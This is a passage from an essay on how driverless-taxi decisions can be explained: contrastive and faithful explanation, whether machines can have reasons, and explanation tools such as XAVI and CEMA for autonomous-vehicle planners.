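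Lipton objects that Lewis's test accepts too many answers. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went to Monash instead. It would still pass the test, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. The taxi example has the same problem. Suppose the taxi had passed another tree's shadow a minute earlier without braking, and the passenger wants to know why it braked for this one. If the software labelled both shadows as pedestrians, the label on the second can't explain the difference. But it passes Lewis's test, because it caused the stop and would not have caused a stop at the first shadow. Lipton would look for a cause of the stop that had no counterpart in the earlier case. Perhaps the second shadow lay in the lane, while the first was on the pavement.

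Comparing two cases also holds fixed everything they have in common, including things the passenger knows nothing about. A short answer can therefore be enough, since it can leave out the weights, the weather and the state of the battery if these were the same at both trees. Lipton admits that the model is too simple as it stands, because real cases usually differ in several ways at once, and some of the differences may have opposing effects.

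Some questions about why one thing happened rather than another have no informative answer. Lewis argues that one can explain a chance event by describing what led up to it, but not why it happened rather than the other possible outcome, because everything leading up to it would have been the same either way. Some planners generate candidate paths at random. If two paths were equally good and chance determined which one the car took, "why left rather than right?" has no informative answer, and an assistant that gave one would be making it up.

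Not everyone accepts that explanations are always contrastive, a dispute that Gijsbers (2018) discusses. People may ask how something came about out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. But a passenger who has just been thrown against a seat belt usually has one in mind, that the car should have kept going.

### Explaining as a conversation

Even a good answer to the right question can fail if it ignores what the listener already knows. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to find out how people explain things to each other. For this point he draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who separated two stages of explanation that engineers tend to treat as one. Someone first works out the cause, then presents it to another person to fill a gap in that person's knowledge.

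Hilton argued that the second stage follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. The printout meets the rule about truth but breaks nearly all the others.

An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, supports this. They gave people a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Participants chose different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the fight. A passenger who was looking out of the window already knows that the road seemed empty, so the explanation needs to include how the software interpreted the shadow.

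Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant information also does harm. They told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. Participants seem to have assumed that the extra facts mattered because someone had provided them. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared in a group told that the facts had been chosen at random.

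Riders may read a car's screen the same way. If it shows a circle around a pedestrian while the car brakes, they may assume that somebody chose to show the pedestrian because the pedestrian caused the braking.

From the whole survey, Miller drew four conclusions for people who build explainable AI:

- **Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't mention the other.
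- **They are selected.** People pick one or two causes out of a great many, and their choice is biased, for example towards whatever was abnormal.
- **Probabilities probably don't matter.** A statistic is unsatisfying unless a cause comes with it. A passenger who hears that such cars brake needlessly once every few thousand miles still doesn't know why this one did.
- **They are social.** The explainer adapts the explanation to what the listener seems to believe.

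Miller concludes that extracting a causal chain from a system and displaying it is not the same as explaining, although a person might be able to work out an explanation from it. Lewis would call the same display a poor act of explaining, and thinks it pointless to argue over whether it counts as explaining at all. For the taxi, the disagreement is mostly about words. On either view, a maker who hands over a printout leaves the passenger to work out the explanation.

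### Does this carry over to machines?

Miller's conclusions are about people explaining things to people, and they apply better to some systems than to others. AI planners are a favourable case. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes explanations that compare the machine's model of a task with the model a human has in mind. Any plan the human might have expected can serve as the foil, and the explanation includes only the relevant differences. But this requires the planner to have an explicit model, expressed in terms a person could share.

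Contrastive explanations are harder to give for neural networks. A counterfactual explanation is contrastive by design, since it identifies changes in the input that would have produced a different output. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that in deep neural networks such explanations produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network go wrong. The alterations may be too faint for anyone to notice. "The car would have driven on if these 400 pixels had been slightly bluer" could be true, and it has the form Miller recommends, but it is useless to a passenger. When people contrast two situations, they already agree on what sort of things could have been different, such as whether somebody was in the road, but no such agreement is built into a network that takes in pixels.

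Finding the foil can also be difficult. Passengers rarely spell it out, and a car can't easily tell whether "why did you do that?" is about braking at all or braking so hard. Miller suggests treating the normal case as the default, which here would be carrying on down the road. That seems a sensible guess for an unexpected stop. (How software might compute the comparison is a separate problem.)

The most serious worry is about the purpose of explaining. Miller points out that if the aim is to make people trust a system, a less likely explanation that convinces them could work better than the true cause. People do explain things to each other this way, but a company that did the same would be using the psychology of explanation to make passengers feel safe whether or not they were. Lewis is stricter. He thinks telling people what they hope to hear has no merit at all, even as something to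 weigh against its being false, although it does help to address the question they care about.

### Levels of description and useful simplifications

"The car braked because it took a shadow for a pedestrian" and "the car braked because unit 4,012 exceeded 0.7" could both be true of the same stop. Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021) matches such answers to the people who need them, using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for studying vision. The top level covers what a system does and why that suits its task, the middle level covers how it does it, step by step, and the bottom level covers where in the machinery those steps take place. A passenger usually needs a top-level answer. An engineer who wants to stop the car braking for shadows needs an answer at the middle level, and sometimes at the bottom.

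This gives Franklin-Hall's problem a practical answer, if not a philosophical one. The printout contains more information, but at a level where the passenger didn't ask anything. There is a catch with trained networks, however. If programmers wrote a rule about pedestrians, then "it brakes for pedestrians" describes the rule. If a network learned to brake from examples, the same sentence is a hypothesis about what it learned, and it may turn out that the network brakes for upright dark shapes. (Whether "to avoid hitting someone" could be the car's own reason, as well as a description of what it does, is a different matter again.)

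High-level descriptions also simplify, and a simplification is strictly speaking false. "It brakes for pedestrians" is not true of pedestrians on the pavement. Hempel and Oppenheim required the premises of an explanation to be true, but scientists routinely explain things with frictionless planes and gases whose molecules take up no space. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations, and they disagree about whether explanations of AI may use them.

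Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that explanations should aim at understanding and that the demand for truth should be relaxed, because he thinks many machine-learning models make it impossible to meet. A simpler model that approximates the complicated one can then provide that understanding. Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) defends such models against the charge that they merely rationalise what the original model did. An idealised model in physics also misrepresents its target, and physicists still learn from it.

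Emily Sullivan accepts the comparison with physics, but her *SIDEs* (2024) proposes a way to separate successful idealisations from deceptive ones and finds that leading methods, including counterfactual explanations, fall short. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions how much interpretability is needed. Krishnan argues that people want it as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve them. Testing a car over millions of miles might show that it is safe, but it would not tell a passenger why the car made a particular stop.

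Sullivan's position seems the most useful for driving. Physicists can ignore friction when it makes little difference to the result, and they can check whether it does. The explanation "It took a shadow for a pedestrian" leaves out the exact score the software gave the shadow, but a reader could still correctly predict from it that the car would have driven on without the mistake. If the car had really braked because of a radar fault, the explanation would be just as simple, but that prediction would be wrong.

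### Faithful and plausible explanations

Woodward's interventions and Lipton's foils together give a precise test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it cites what the decision depended on. An explanation of the form "the car did *A* rather than *B* because *F*" is faithful if an intervention that changed *F*, and left alone any causes that don't work through *F*, would have led the car to do *B*. For the taxi, the test is to delete the pedestrian label and see whether the car continues at 40 mph.

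An answer to "why *A* rather than *B*?" must cite something whose change would have produced *B*, not merely prevented *A*. "Because the battery was charged" therefore fails to answer "why did the taxi brake rather than continue?" With a dead battery, the taxi would not have braked on that stretch of road, but it would not have been driving along it either.

The engineer also has to decide what to replace *F* with. Changing the label from "pedestrian" to "other" might leave an unknown object in the lane, and the car might brake for that. Deleting the object would leave the lane clear. Van Fraassen noticed this problem in ordinary talk about what would have happened. "If Tom had lit the fuse, there would have been an explosion" seems true to someone thinking of the gunpowder and false to someone thinking of how careful Tom is. An engineer testing faithfulness therefore needs to specify the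 replacement, and the passenger's foil helps in choosing it. A passenger who expected the car to treat the road as empty is asking about a road with nothing in it.

Deleting the label, like covering patches of a camera image, can miss a cause when something else, such as a radar fault, would have stopped the car anyway. Woodward explicitly sets such cases aside. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, as Miller summarises it, allows a cause to consist of several events, provided none is superfluous. The engineer would then have to remove the label and the fault together. Ten candidate factors give 1,023 combinations, so in practice somebody has to guess which ones are worth testing.

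A single end-to-end network may have no separate "pedestrian" label that engineers could delete. Woodward requires a clear idea of what it would be to change the factor an explanation cites, and he notes that we have no coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout. It can be almost as unclear which activations engineers would have to change, and to what values, for the network to represent the same scene without the pedestrian. They can instead edit the shadow out of the camera images, which shows whether the braking depended on the shadow but not whether the network had taken it for a person.

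A plausible explanation only has to sound right to the listener. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, without examining the car, so a high score is no evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a car brakes hard for the shadow of a tree, and the recording contains no child. The explanation "A child was about to run out from behind that van" would satisfy most passengers, but it is false. The faithful explanation, that the car braked for a shadow, may sound like an excuse to a shaken passenger.

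## Whether a machine can have reasons

A person could make the taxi's mistake. Suppose a woman driving home at dusk takes the shadow of a tree for a child in her lane and brakes hard. When her passenger asks why, she says, "I thought there was a child." She is admitting a mistake and also giving her reason. The passenger can now see what she was trying to do and why braking made sense to her. The taxi braked after its software labelled a similar shadow a pedestrian. "It thought someone was there" sounds like the same kind of answer, but philosophers disagree about whether it could give the taxi's reason for braking.

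### The driver's reasons

A driver brakes because she mistakenly believes there is a child in the road. A child there would have been a normative reason to brake. Her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acted, was that there was a child in the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) adds a third kind, the explanatory reason, which is anything that explains the action, such as the fact that she believed there was a child. Many philosophers use only the first two kinds. Maria Alvarez, who defends all three, admits in *How Many Kinds of Reasons* that this conflicts with much of the literature.

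The driver's belief explains her braking, but she was thinking about the road, not about her belief. Occasionally a belief is itself someone's motivating reason, as when a man sees a doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him. Similarly, if the driver kept seeing children who weren't there, her belief that she had seen another would be a reason to pull over and let someone else drive.

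An action can also fit a normative reason by accident. Suppose a radar fault stops a car just before a child runs out from behind a van. The child was a good reason to stop, but the car stopped because of the fault.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who acts on a mistaken belief has a reason to act. In an example from Bernard Williams, discussed in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol. Objectivists hold that he has no normative reason to drink it, whatever he believes. Perspectivists hold that he does, because his belief is reasonable, and they would say the same of the driver. Philosophers also disagree about whether a falsehood can be a reason at all. "Her reason was that there was a child, but there wasn't one" sounds inconsistent. Alvarez argues that reasons for acting are facts, so the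 driver had only an apparent reason.

Carmakers have to word explanations to passengers carefully. If a driverless taxi brakes because it mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, "The car braked for a pedestrian" is false, and so is "The car braked because it detected a pedestrian", since both imply that there was a pedestrian. Only something like "The car mistook a shadow for a pedestrian" is true.

### Anscombe's "why?" and Davidson's causes

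In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that intentional actions are those to which the question "why?" applies in a special sense, as a request for the person's reason for acting. A driver who says "I didn't realise I was braking" rejects the question. Other answers give a cause but no reason. If a loud bang made her foot jerk down, the bang explains the braking but wasn't her reason for it.

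Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. The driver doesn't watch her foot to find out that she is braking. If a voice assistant in a taxi used the planner's log to explain why the car braked, it would be relying on recorded evidence, much as an accident investigator does. Its explanation might be more accurate than the driver's, since people sometimes unknowingly make up reasons for what they did. But the assistant would be reporting on another program, so the planner would not be giving its own reasons, even if it had any.

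Donald Davidson raised a different problem in 1963. Suppose someone was following the driver too closely, and she knew that braking would annoy him. Annoying him and sparing the child both counted in favour of braking, but she braked only because of the child. Davidson explained the difference by arguing that a reason for which someone acts is a cause of the action. He identified the reason with a pair of mental states, in this case her desire not to hit anyone and her belief that braking would prevent it. Most philosophers now deny that motivating reasons are mental states, but this is compatible with Davidson's point about causes.

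That point seems to help the case that the taxi has reasons, because engineers can test causes by deleting the pedestrian label and replaying the drive. But Davidson saw that causing an action isn't enough to be a reason for it. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and realises that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused him to drop the man, but he didn't drop him for a reason. To be his reason, they would have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that is.

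The same thing could happen in a car. Suppose the pedestrian label makes the software save extra data, which overloads the processor. A monitoring program notices the delay and triggers an emergency stop. If engineers delete the label, the car doesn't brake. "The car braked because it labelled a shadow as a pedestrian" therefore passes the test for a faithful explanation, but "The car braked to avoid a pedestrian" is false. In a modular car, engineers could at least trace the steps from the label to the braking and check whether the label affected the braking by changing how the planner compared its options. In a single network, it may be unclear which steps would count as the right ones.

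### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the taxi has reasons. Suppose its planner works by giving each possible trajectory a score and picking the highest. A trained network produces the scores, perhaps 0.83 for braking and 0.41 for carrying on. The argument goes:

1. To give one's reason is to report what one acted on.
2. Acting on a reason requires treating a consideration as counting in favour of the action.
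3. A planner that picks the highest learned score treats nothing as counting in favour of anything.
4. So it can report causes, but it has no reasons to give.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a well-known argument of this sort about weapons in 2015. As Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, summarises it, deploying autonomous weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. (Simpson thinks the argument is unsound.)

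In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) quotes the main example used by Purves and his colleagues. A sociopath joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and fights in a just war. He obeys the rules about whom he may attack and how much force he may use, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason not to do it. Purves and his colleagues argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be just as troubled by sending a machine.

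The sociopath in the example lacks moral reasons, but he has others. If someone asks why he fired, he can say that he had orders. Similarly, a driver who stops for children only to protect her insurance discount has a reason, though not an admirable one. The example therefore doesn't show that machines have no reasons at all. To show that, the three philosophers need a claim about what it takes to treat something as a reason. They mention two accounts. On one, the agent must have something like a belief that the consideration is a reason. On the other, the consideration must strike the agent as salient when the agent thinks about the action. They hold that AI can meet neither condition, and this is the claim their opponents have to answer.

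They don't want their argument to rule out driverless cars, which, unlike weapons, are not built to kill and would rarely make lethal decisions. But they also find it plausible that no autonomous system is good enough to make such decisions. Dombrovszki finds the distinction between cars and weapons unpersuasive. It matters little for the passenger's question, because a planner that has no reasons for its lethal decisions also has none for routine ones, such as slowing for a speed bump.

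One response is to accept that a machine cannot have reasons and see this as an advantage. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right reason but might not. Similarly, a taxi without reasons would never brake out of spite at the driver behind. This may be a good argument for letting the taxi drive, but it doesn't help a passenger who wants to know why it stopped.

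### Dogs, toddlers and the intentional stance

The best support for the second premise is an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on radios, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good about turning them on. He doesn't seem to be acting for a reason, and a planner that simply picks the highest-scoring option looks rather like him. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* develops an account of acting for a reason in this tradition and extends it to belief.

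The usual objection is that animals and young children seem to act for reasons too. A dog runs to the door because it hears its owner's car, though it probably has no concept of a reason. So if treating something as counting in favour of an action means judging that it is a reason, the premise excludes dogs and toddlers. A weaker reading might require only that the consideration makes the agent more inclined to act, that other considerations can outweigh it, and that it stops influencing the agent once the agent learns it is false. Dogs probably pass that test, but some machines may too. The sceptic needs a reading that includes dogs but excludes planners. Perhaps going to the door feels attractive to the dog, while a planner feels nothing, but that would make the argument about consciousness.

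Functionalists take the weaker reading further. They hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what produces it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour results. On this view, the belief that there is a child in the road is roughly whatever state is normally produced by children in the road and leads to braking when combined with the aim of not hitting anyone. The taxi's pedestrian label has some of these causes and effects. But the driver's belief would also make her look round for a parent, wonder what a child was doing out at dusk, and tell someone about it later. The label has none of these further effects, so a functionalist could call it a very limited sort of belief or deny that it is one.

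The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to tell combatants from noncombatants, as human soldiers do, and also respond appropriately when people blame them. An autonomous taxi can usually tell a child from a shadow, but it does not drive differently when people blame it. Its driving changes only when engineers change its software.

Daniel Dennett requires even less of the machine. In his terms, someone takes the intentional stance when they predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. A chess player does this when she asks what move the computer will want to make. The alternatives are to predict from how the system was designed to work, or from its physics. Dennett argues that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system does, there is no further question about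 whether it *really* has beliefs.

This can seem far too easy, because even a lectern would qualify as having beliefs. Dennett imagined one that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it behaves exactly as predicted. He answers that attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, because everyone already knew it would stay put. Attributing them to a driverless taxi does help. A rider who assumes that the taxi wants to reach the airport without hitting anyone can predict that it will go round a closed road, which would be very hard to work out from the weights of its networks.

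The intentional stance, however, explains the Tempe crash poorly. The software had labelled an object in the car's path a bicycle and then delayed braking for a second. No sensible combination of belief and goal explains this, because a driver who believed there was a bicycle ahead and wanted to avoid it would have braked. Explaining it requires knowing that the engineers built in a delay. Dennett allows for this, since he expects people to explain a system by its design instead when it misbehaves. But passengers mostly ask for reasons when a car has done something strange, which is when the intentional stance is least reliable.

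Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, gives a practical defence of explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. People justify even official, high-stakes decisions in these everyday terms, without having to describe their neural activity. Zerilli argues that the same sort of explanation is often enough to assess whether a machine's decision was justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. He accepts that such an explanation may omit or even misdescribe how a network computes its output, and that some cases need a deeper one.

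The explanation "It took the shadow for a person and wanted to avoid hitting them" implies that the car would have driven on if it had recognized the shadow as a shadow, and that it would have braked for a real person in the same place. Engineers can check both in a simulator without settling whether the car has beliefs.

### Planners with goals and rules

The third premise is about planners that use a single learned score, and not all planners do. Some add up separate costs for each trajectory. Suppose the formula is:

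cost = 10,000 × (probability of a collision) + discomfort + delay

If the taxi carries on, it has a 2% chance of hitting someone, which gives a penalty of 200. If it brakes, the chance falls to 0.01%, which gives a penalty of 1, but discomfort adds 20 and delay adds 5. The total for braking is 26, so the planner brakes. The lower risk counts in favour of braking by 199 points, while discomfort and delay count against it by 25. This looks a lot like weighing what philosophers call pro tanto reasons, which favour an action but can be outweighed by others.

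This picture of reasons is crude, since they don't always add up so neatly. Some philosophers think that certain moral reasons silence competing considerations instead of outweighing them. For example, no amount of saved time seems to count in favour of driving into someone. A programmer can imitate this with a rule that rejects any trajectory likely to hit a person, whatever its other merits.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a machine that uses explicit reasons. The design combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, with a filter that removes impermissible actions. The filter's rules come from a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty. Each rule links a morally relevant fact to a type of action it favours, and a priority order settles conflicts between rules. A "moral judge" gives the program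 feedback so it can learn better rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes agents of this kind that recognise normative reasons, infer obligations from them, and are bound by those obligations.

A taxi built this way might have one rule that favours stopping when a person is in the lane, and a lower-priority rule that favours not braking hard when a lorry is close behind. If the filter then removed every trajectory except a hard stop, "because someone was in the lane" would name a fact the system had used in favour of stopping, or at least something it had represented as a fact.

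The sceptic can reply that calling a rule a reason doesn't make it one. *Acting for the Right Reasons* labels its facts with letters such as *B* and *D*, and the program would run the same way whatever they stood for. But a driver's neurons aren't labelled either. A state in the taxi's software is connected to people in the road because cameras and perception software produce it when people are there. This answer works well for "someone is in the lane" but less well for "that counts in favour of stopping", which in the software is just a link between a fact and an action, with a place in a priority order. Anyone who accepted the weaker reading of the second premise will probably think such a link is enough.

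Purves and his co-authors also object that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. According to the blog post *should we stop killer robots* (2015), their case depends on metaphysical and ethical assumptions that not everyone shares. Even if they are right about hard moral choices, stopping for a child in the road is not a hard choice.

A planner with only a learned score might also respond to considerations in a way that its designers can't see. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes testing this by comparing how readily an agent gives up helping others, and how readily it gives up something morally neutral, as each requires more sacrifice. Someone who helps because it matters should be slower to give up helping. The researchers tried only the helping part of the test, on trained agents that could help another agent. They concluded that they couldn't yet say anything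 about the agents' moral cognition, because agents that kept helping might have been inflexible about everything.

Engineers could make stopping a greater disadvantage for a taxi, for instance by increasing the delay it causes. If the car still yielded to pedestrians but gave up lane changes that only made the ride smoother, that would be evidence that its training had given people a special priority. The test could provide evidence against the third premise even if nobody could find that priority in the network's weights. It would provide little evidence about why the car made any particular stop, because a car that generally gives people priority can still brake for a shadow.

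### Borrowing the makers' reasons

A press officer can give the government's reasons for a sugar tax without having had any part in the decision, which casts doubt on the first premise. Perhaps a car can similarly give reasons that aren't its own, because the people who built it had reasons for making it behave as it does. Dombrovszki objects that Purves and his co-authors ignore the developers' intentions when they compare weapons to a sociopath.

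This works well when someone wrote the rule. If an investigator asks why the Tempe car waited a second before braking, a true answer is that Uber's engineers wanted to keep it from braking violently for hazards that didn't exist. That was their motivating reason in the full sense, though it was a reason for the rule and not for what happened that night. People often accept answers like this. A bus driver who won't let someone off between stops may explain that the company thinks it's unsafe, even if the driver has never considered whether it is.

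Identifying a reason is much harder when nobody wrote the policy, which in machine learning is whatever determines what a system does in each situation. Suppose a network learns to drive a taxi from recordings of people and picks up their habit of slowing down near parked police cars. The drivers slowed down because they feared a fine, but the taxi keeps to the speed limit, so that reason doesn't apply to it. The engineers had reasons for collecting the recordings and training the network, but they never noticed this habit and had no reason for it. If a passenger asked why the taxi had slowed down, the company could truthfully explain where the habit came from, but it would be making up a reason if it said the taxi slows down to protect officers at the roadside.

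The engineers might later discover the habit, decide that it does protect officers, and keep it. They would have a reason for leaving it in, and the company could give that reason honestly. But the company can only do this for habits that somebody has noticed and thought about, and a large network may have thousands that nobody has. If the company says only that it trained the car to avoid collisions, its answer is no better than the prototype assistant's line that safety is the top priority, which would fit any stop.

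Dennett describes reasons that nobody needs to have in mind, which he calls free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for the cuckoo. The behaviour evolved for that reason, but the chick doesn't need to know it. Training in a simulator can produce something similar. If braking for people reduced simulated crashes, and training strengthened it for that reason, then there is a reason why the network brakes for people, even if neither the network nor the engineers had it in mind. There is no such reason for braking for shadows, because it prevents no crashes and would be a side effect of learning to brake for people.

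### How people explain what cars do

Passengers will have their own way of talking about cars, whatever philosophers decide. The psychologist Bertram Malle argues that people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, but usually explain intentional behaviour by the person's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which the person acted. Sometimes they give what Malle calls the causal history of those reasons, such as upbringing or character, which the person need not have had in mind.

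| Type of explanation | The driver | The taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | She thought there was a child in the road. | It thought there was a pedestrian in the road. |
| Causal history of a reason | She has been nervous since an accident last year. | Its training recordings contained very few long shadows. |
| Cause of unintentional behaviour | Her foot slipped. | A loose connector cut off a sensor. |

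Much of what a company can say about a learned policy belongs in the middle row. An answer about training recordings may be true and useful, but it counts as the history of a reason only if the taxi had a reason. A sceptic who doubts that it did would move the answer to the bottom row.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle compared how people explain the behaviour of robots and humans in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019). People used the same types of explanation for both, including reasons, but in slightly different proportions. De Graaf and Malle had already argued in 2017 that autonomous systems should explain themselves in these terms because people would expect them to.

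For their paper *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) made 14 short animations of a blue car in traffic, seen from above. In one, the car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, and then stops for pedestrians. In another, a ball rolls out from behind a truck, the car brakes sharply, and a child appears.

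In the first of two studies, 54 people watched seven animations each. In response to four separate prompts about each animation, they described what a blue car did, explained why it had done this and not something else to reach its goal, explained how the scene had influenced it, and said what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Half the participants read that the car was a "self-driving car", and the other half only that it was a "car".

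In the second study, 382 other people rated the resulting 986 explanations, but not the plain descriptions. They rated how much each explanation was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed it was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score.

The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better people rated it, and this predicted both quality and trust better than anything else the researchers measured. One participant's explanation of the right-turn animation, that the car had acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, scored 4.8 out of 5 for quality. "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of responses contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to".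 This is a rough measure, because the researchers also counted "have to", which needn't express a purpose.

People rated causal explanations, which described what had influenced the car, as highly as explanations of why it had acted, and 73% of the explanations mixed at least two types. They gave the lowest ratings to descriptions of changes that would have made the car act differently, perhaps partly because the prompt for these didn't ask for an explanation of what had happened. In an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, people preferred this kind of explanation when a simple program judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a more complex system, such as a car, as an agent with goals.

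People found talk of goals no less satisfying when it was about a machine, although the researchers had expected that they might. Explanations written by people who had read "self-driving car" got much the same ratings as those written by people who had read "car", and a statistical comparison favoured no effect by about 50 to 1. The researchers conclude that people are quite willing to talk as if autonomous vehicles believed and wanted things.

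However, the researchers varied only what the people writing the explanations read. Several of the rating questions referred to "the self-driving car" whichever version the writer had seen. The study therefore shows that people write about the two kinds of car in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether a listener would judge "it wanted to let them cross" differently if a human were driving. All the participants were in the United States, and the study didn't test whether explanations about goals helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

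People can talk about a car's goals without believing that it has any. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that people also say their laptop "won't talk to the printer". They warn that after a crash, a company could draw attention away from the car's designers by talking about what the car wanted.

The study can't show whether people were right about the car's goals, because the blue car was an animation, not driven by any particular AI model. Participants could give highly rated explanations of what it was trying to do just by watching it move. A company could produce equally well-rated explanations with a program that used only the car's visible movements and no data from its planner.

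## Explaining a manoeuvre by comparing it with alternatives

Someone who has only watched a car move can write an explanation that people rate highly, but it may not give the real reason for the car's decision. To find out what the decision depended on, software has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Planners that already choose manoeuvres by comparing alternatives are well suited to this.

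Two kinds of comparison can help explain why a car stopped at a crossing. "If the pedestrians hadn't been crossing, the car wouldn't have stopped" describes what the car would have done in a different scene. "If the car hadn't stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" describes what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Gyevnar and colleagues, who give both examples, point out that the second gives a reason for stopping, while the first gives only a cause. Software with a planner and a simulator can compute both kinds of comparison.

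### Changing the manoeuvre

A group at the University of Edinburgh has built several explanation programs around a planner called IGP2, which chooses among a few actions, such as continuing, changing lanes, taking an exit or stopping. IGP2 first estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading by assuming that its driver behaves rationally. It then runs many short simulations. In each one, it picks a path for every other vehicle at random, according to those estimates, tries out a sequence of actions, and scores the result using a weighted sum of factors such as travel time, jerkiness and collisions.

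*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents XAVI, a program that turns the finished search into answers. In its main example, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, evidently to turn right at the next junction, and the self-driving car moves to the left lane. The passenger asks why their car changed lanes instead of going straight.

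XAVI stores the search as a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, and uses it to find the most likely outcome of going straight. For each part *R* of the score, it then calculates:

Δ*R* = (average *R* after changing lanes) − (average *R* after going straight)

XAVI's answer starts with the outcome that differs most between the two manoeuvres, which here is travel time. XAVI also estimates which vehicle mattered most, then fills in a sentence template. The answer is roughly that if the car had gone straight, it would probably have arrived later, because vehicle 1 was probably going to move right and turn off. In some runs the two cars started close together, and XAVI gave a likely collision as the result of going straight.

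The researchers tried XAVI in two simulated scenarios, with ten runs of each, and compared its answers with explanations by IGP2's developers. They didn't ask any passengers. They built XAVI to follow the planner's own search, but concede that they can't claim it is totally faithful to the planner without a formal proof.

XAVI's weakest step is identifying which vehicle influenced the car's decision. It measures how much the probabilities of the car's actions shift once one vehicle's path is fixed. If IGP2 predicts only one path for that vehicle, fixing it changes nothing and the measure is zero, even if the car is swerving to avoid that vehicle. The researchers say that planning again with each vehicle removed would be more robust but may take a lot of computing. XAVI also has no data for answering a passenger's question about an action that the search never tried.

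### Changing the traffic

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, went on to build CEMA, which compares different versions of the traffic as well as different manoeuvres. It works like this:

1. Go back to a moment before the manoeuvre.
2. Simulate many futures from there, with the other vehicles behaving in different ways.
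3. Record whether the car performs the manoeuvre in each one, and find out which features of the traffic go with it.
4. Put the strongest feature into words.

This invented example is simpler than what CEMA actually does. A taxi brakes as it is about to turn left across the opposite lane. An engineer rewinds the recording two seconds and runs 100 simulations of each version of the scene.

| Change to the scene | Taxi brakes before the change | Taxi brakes after the change | Difference |
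|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the oncoming car | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Raise the speed limit | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.05 |

The answer is therefore "The taxi braked because a car was coming the other way." The taxi still brakes in 20 simulations without that car, perhaps because the turn is tight. The 0.70 is a difference between two rates, and it doesn't mean the oncoming car was 70% responsible.

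CEMA doesn't remove one factor at a time. It lets the other vehicles' behaviour vary at random across 100 simulations and describes each simulation by yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 slows down or turns right. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula that predicts the probability of the manoeuvre from all the features at once, and ranks the features by their weights. With a single factor, the weight is the change in the logarithm of the odds. For the oncoming car that would be:

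ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ 3.6

The speed limit would get about 0.5, so the ranking is the same as in the table.

To find out what a manoeuvre was for, CEMA compares the average scores of simulations with and without it, much as XAVI does. In the lane-change scenario it can therefore answer a series of questions. The car will change lanes to reach its goal sooner. That is quicker because vehicle 1 "will be slower than us", and vehicle 1 will be slower because it is going to brake and turn right. (The researchers translated each question into code by hand. A taxi would need software to do this, and passengers' questions are often vague.)

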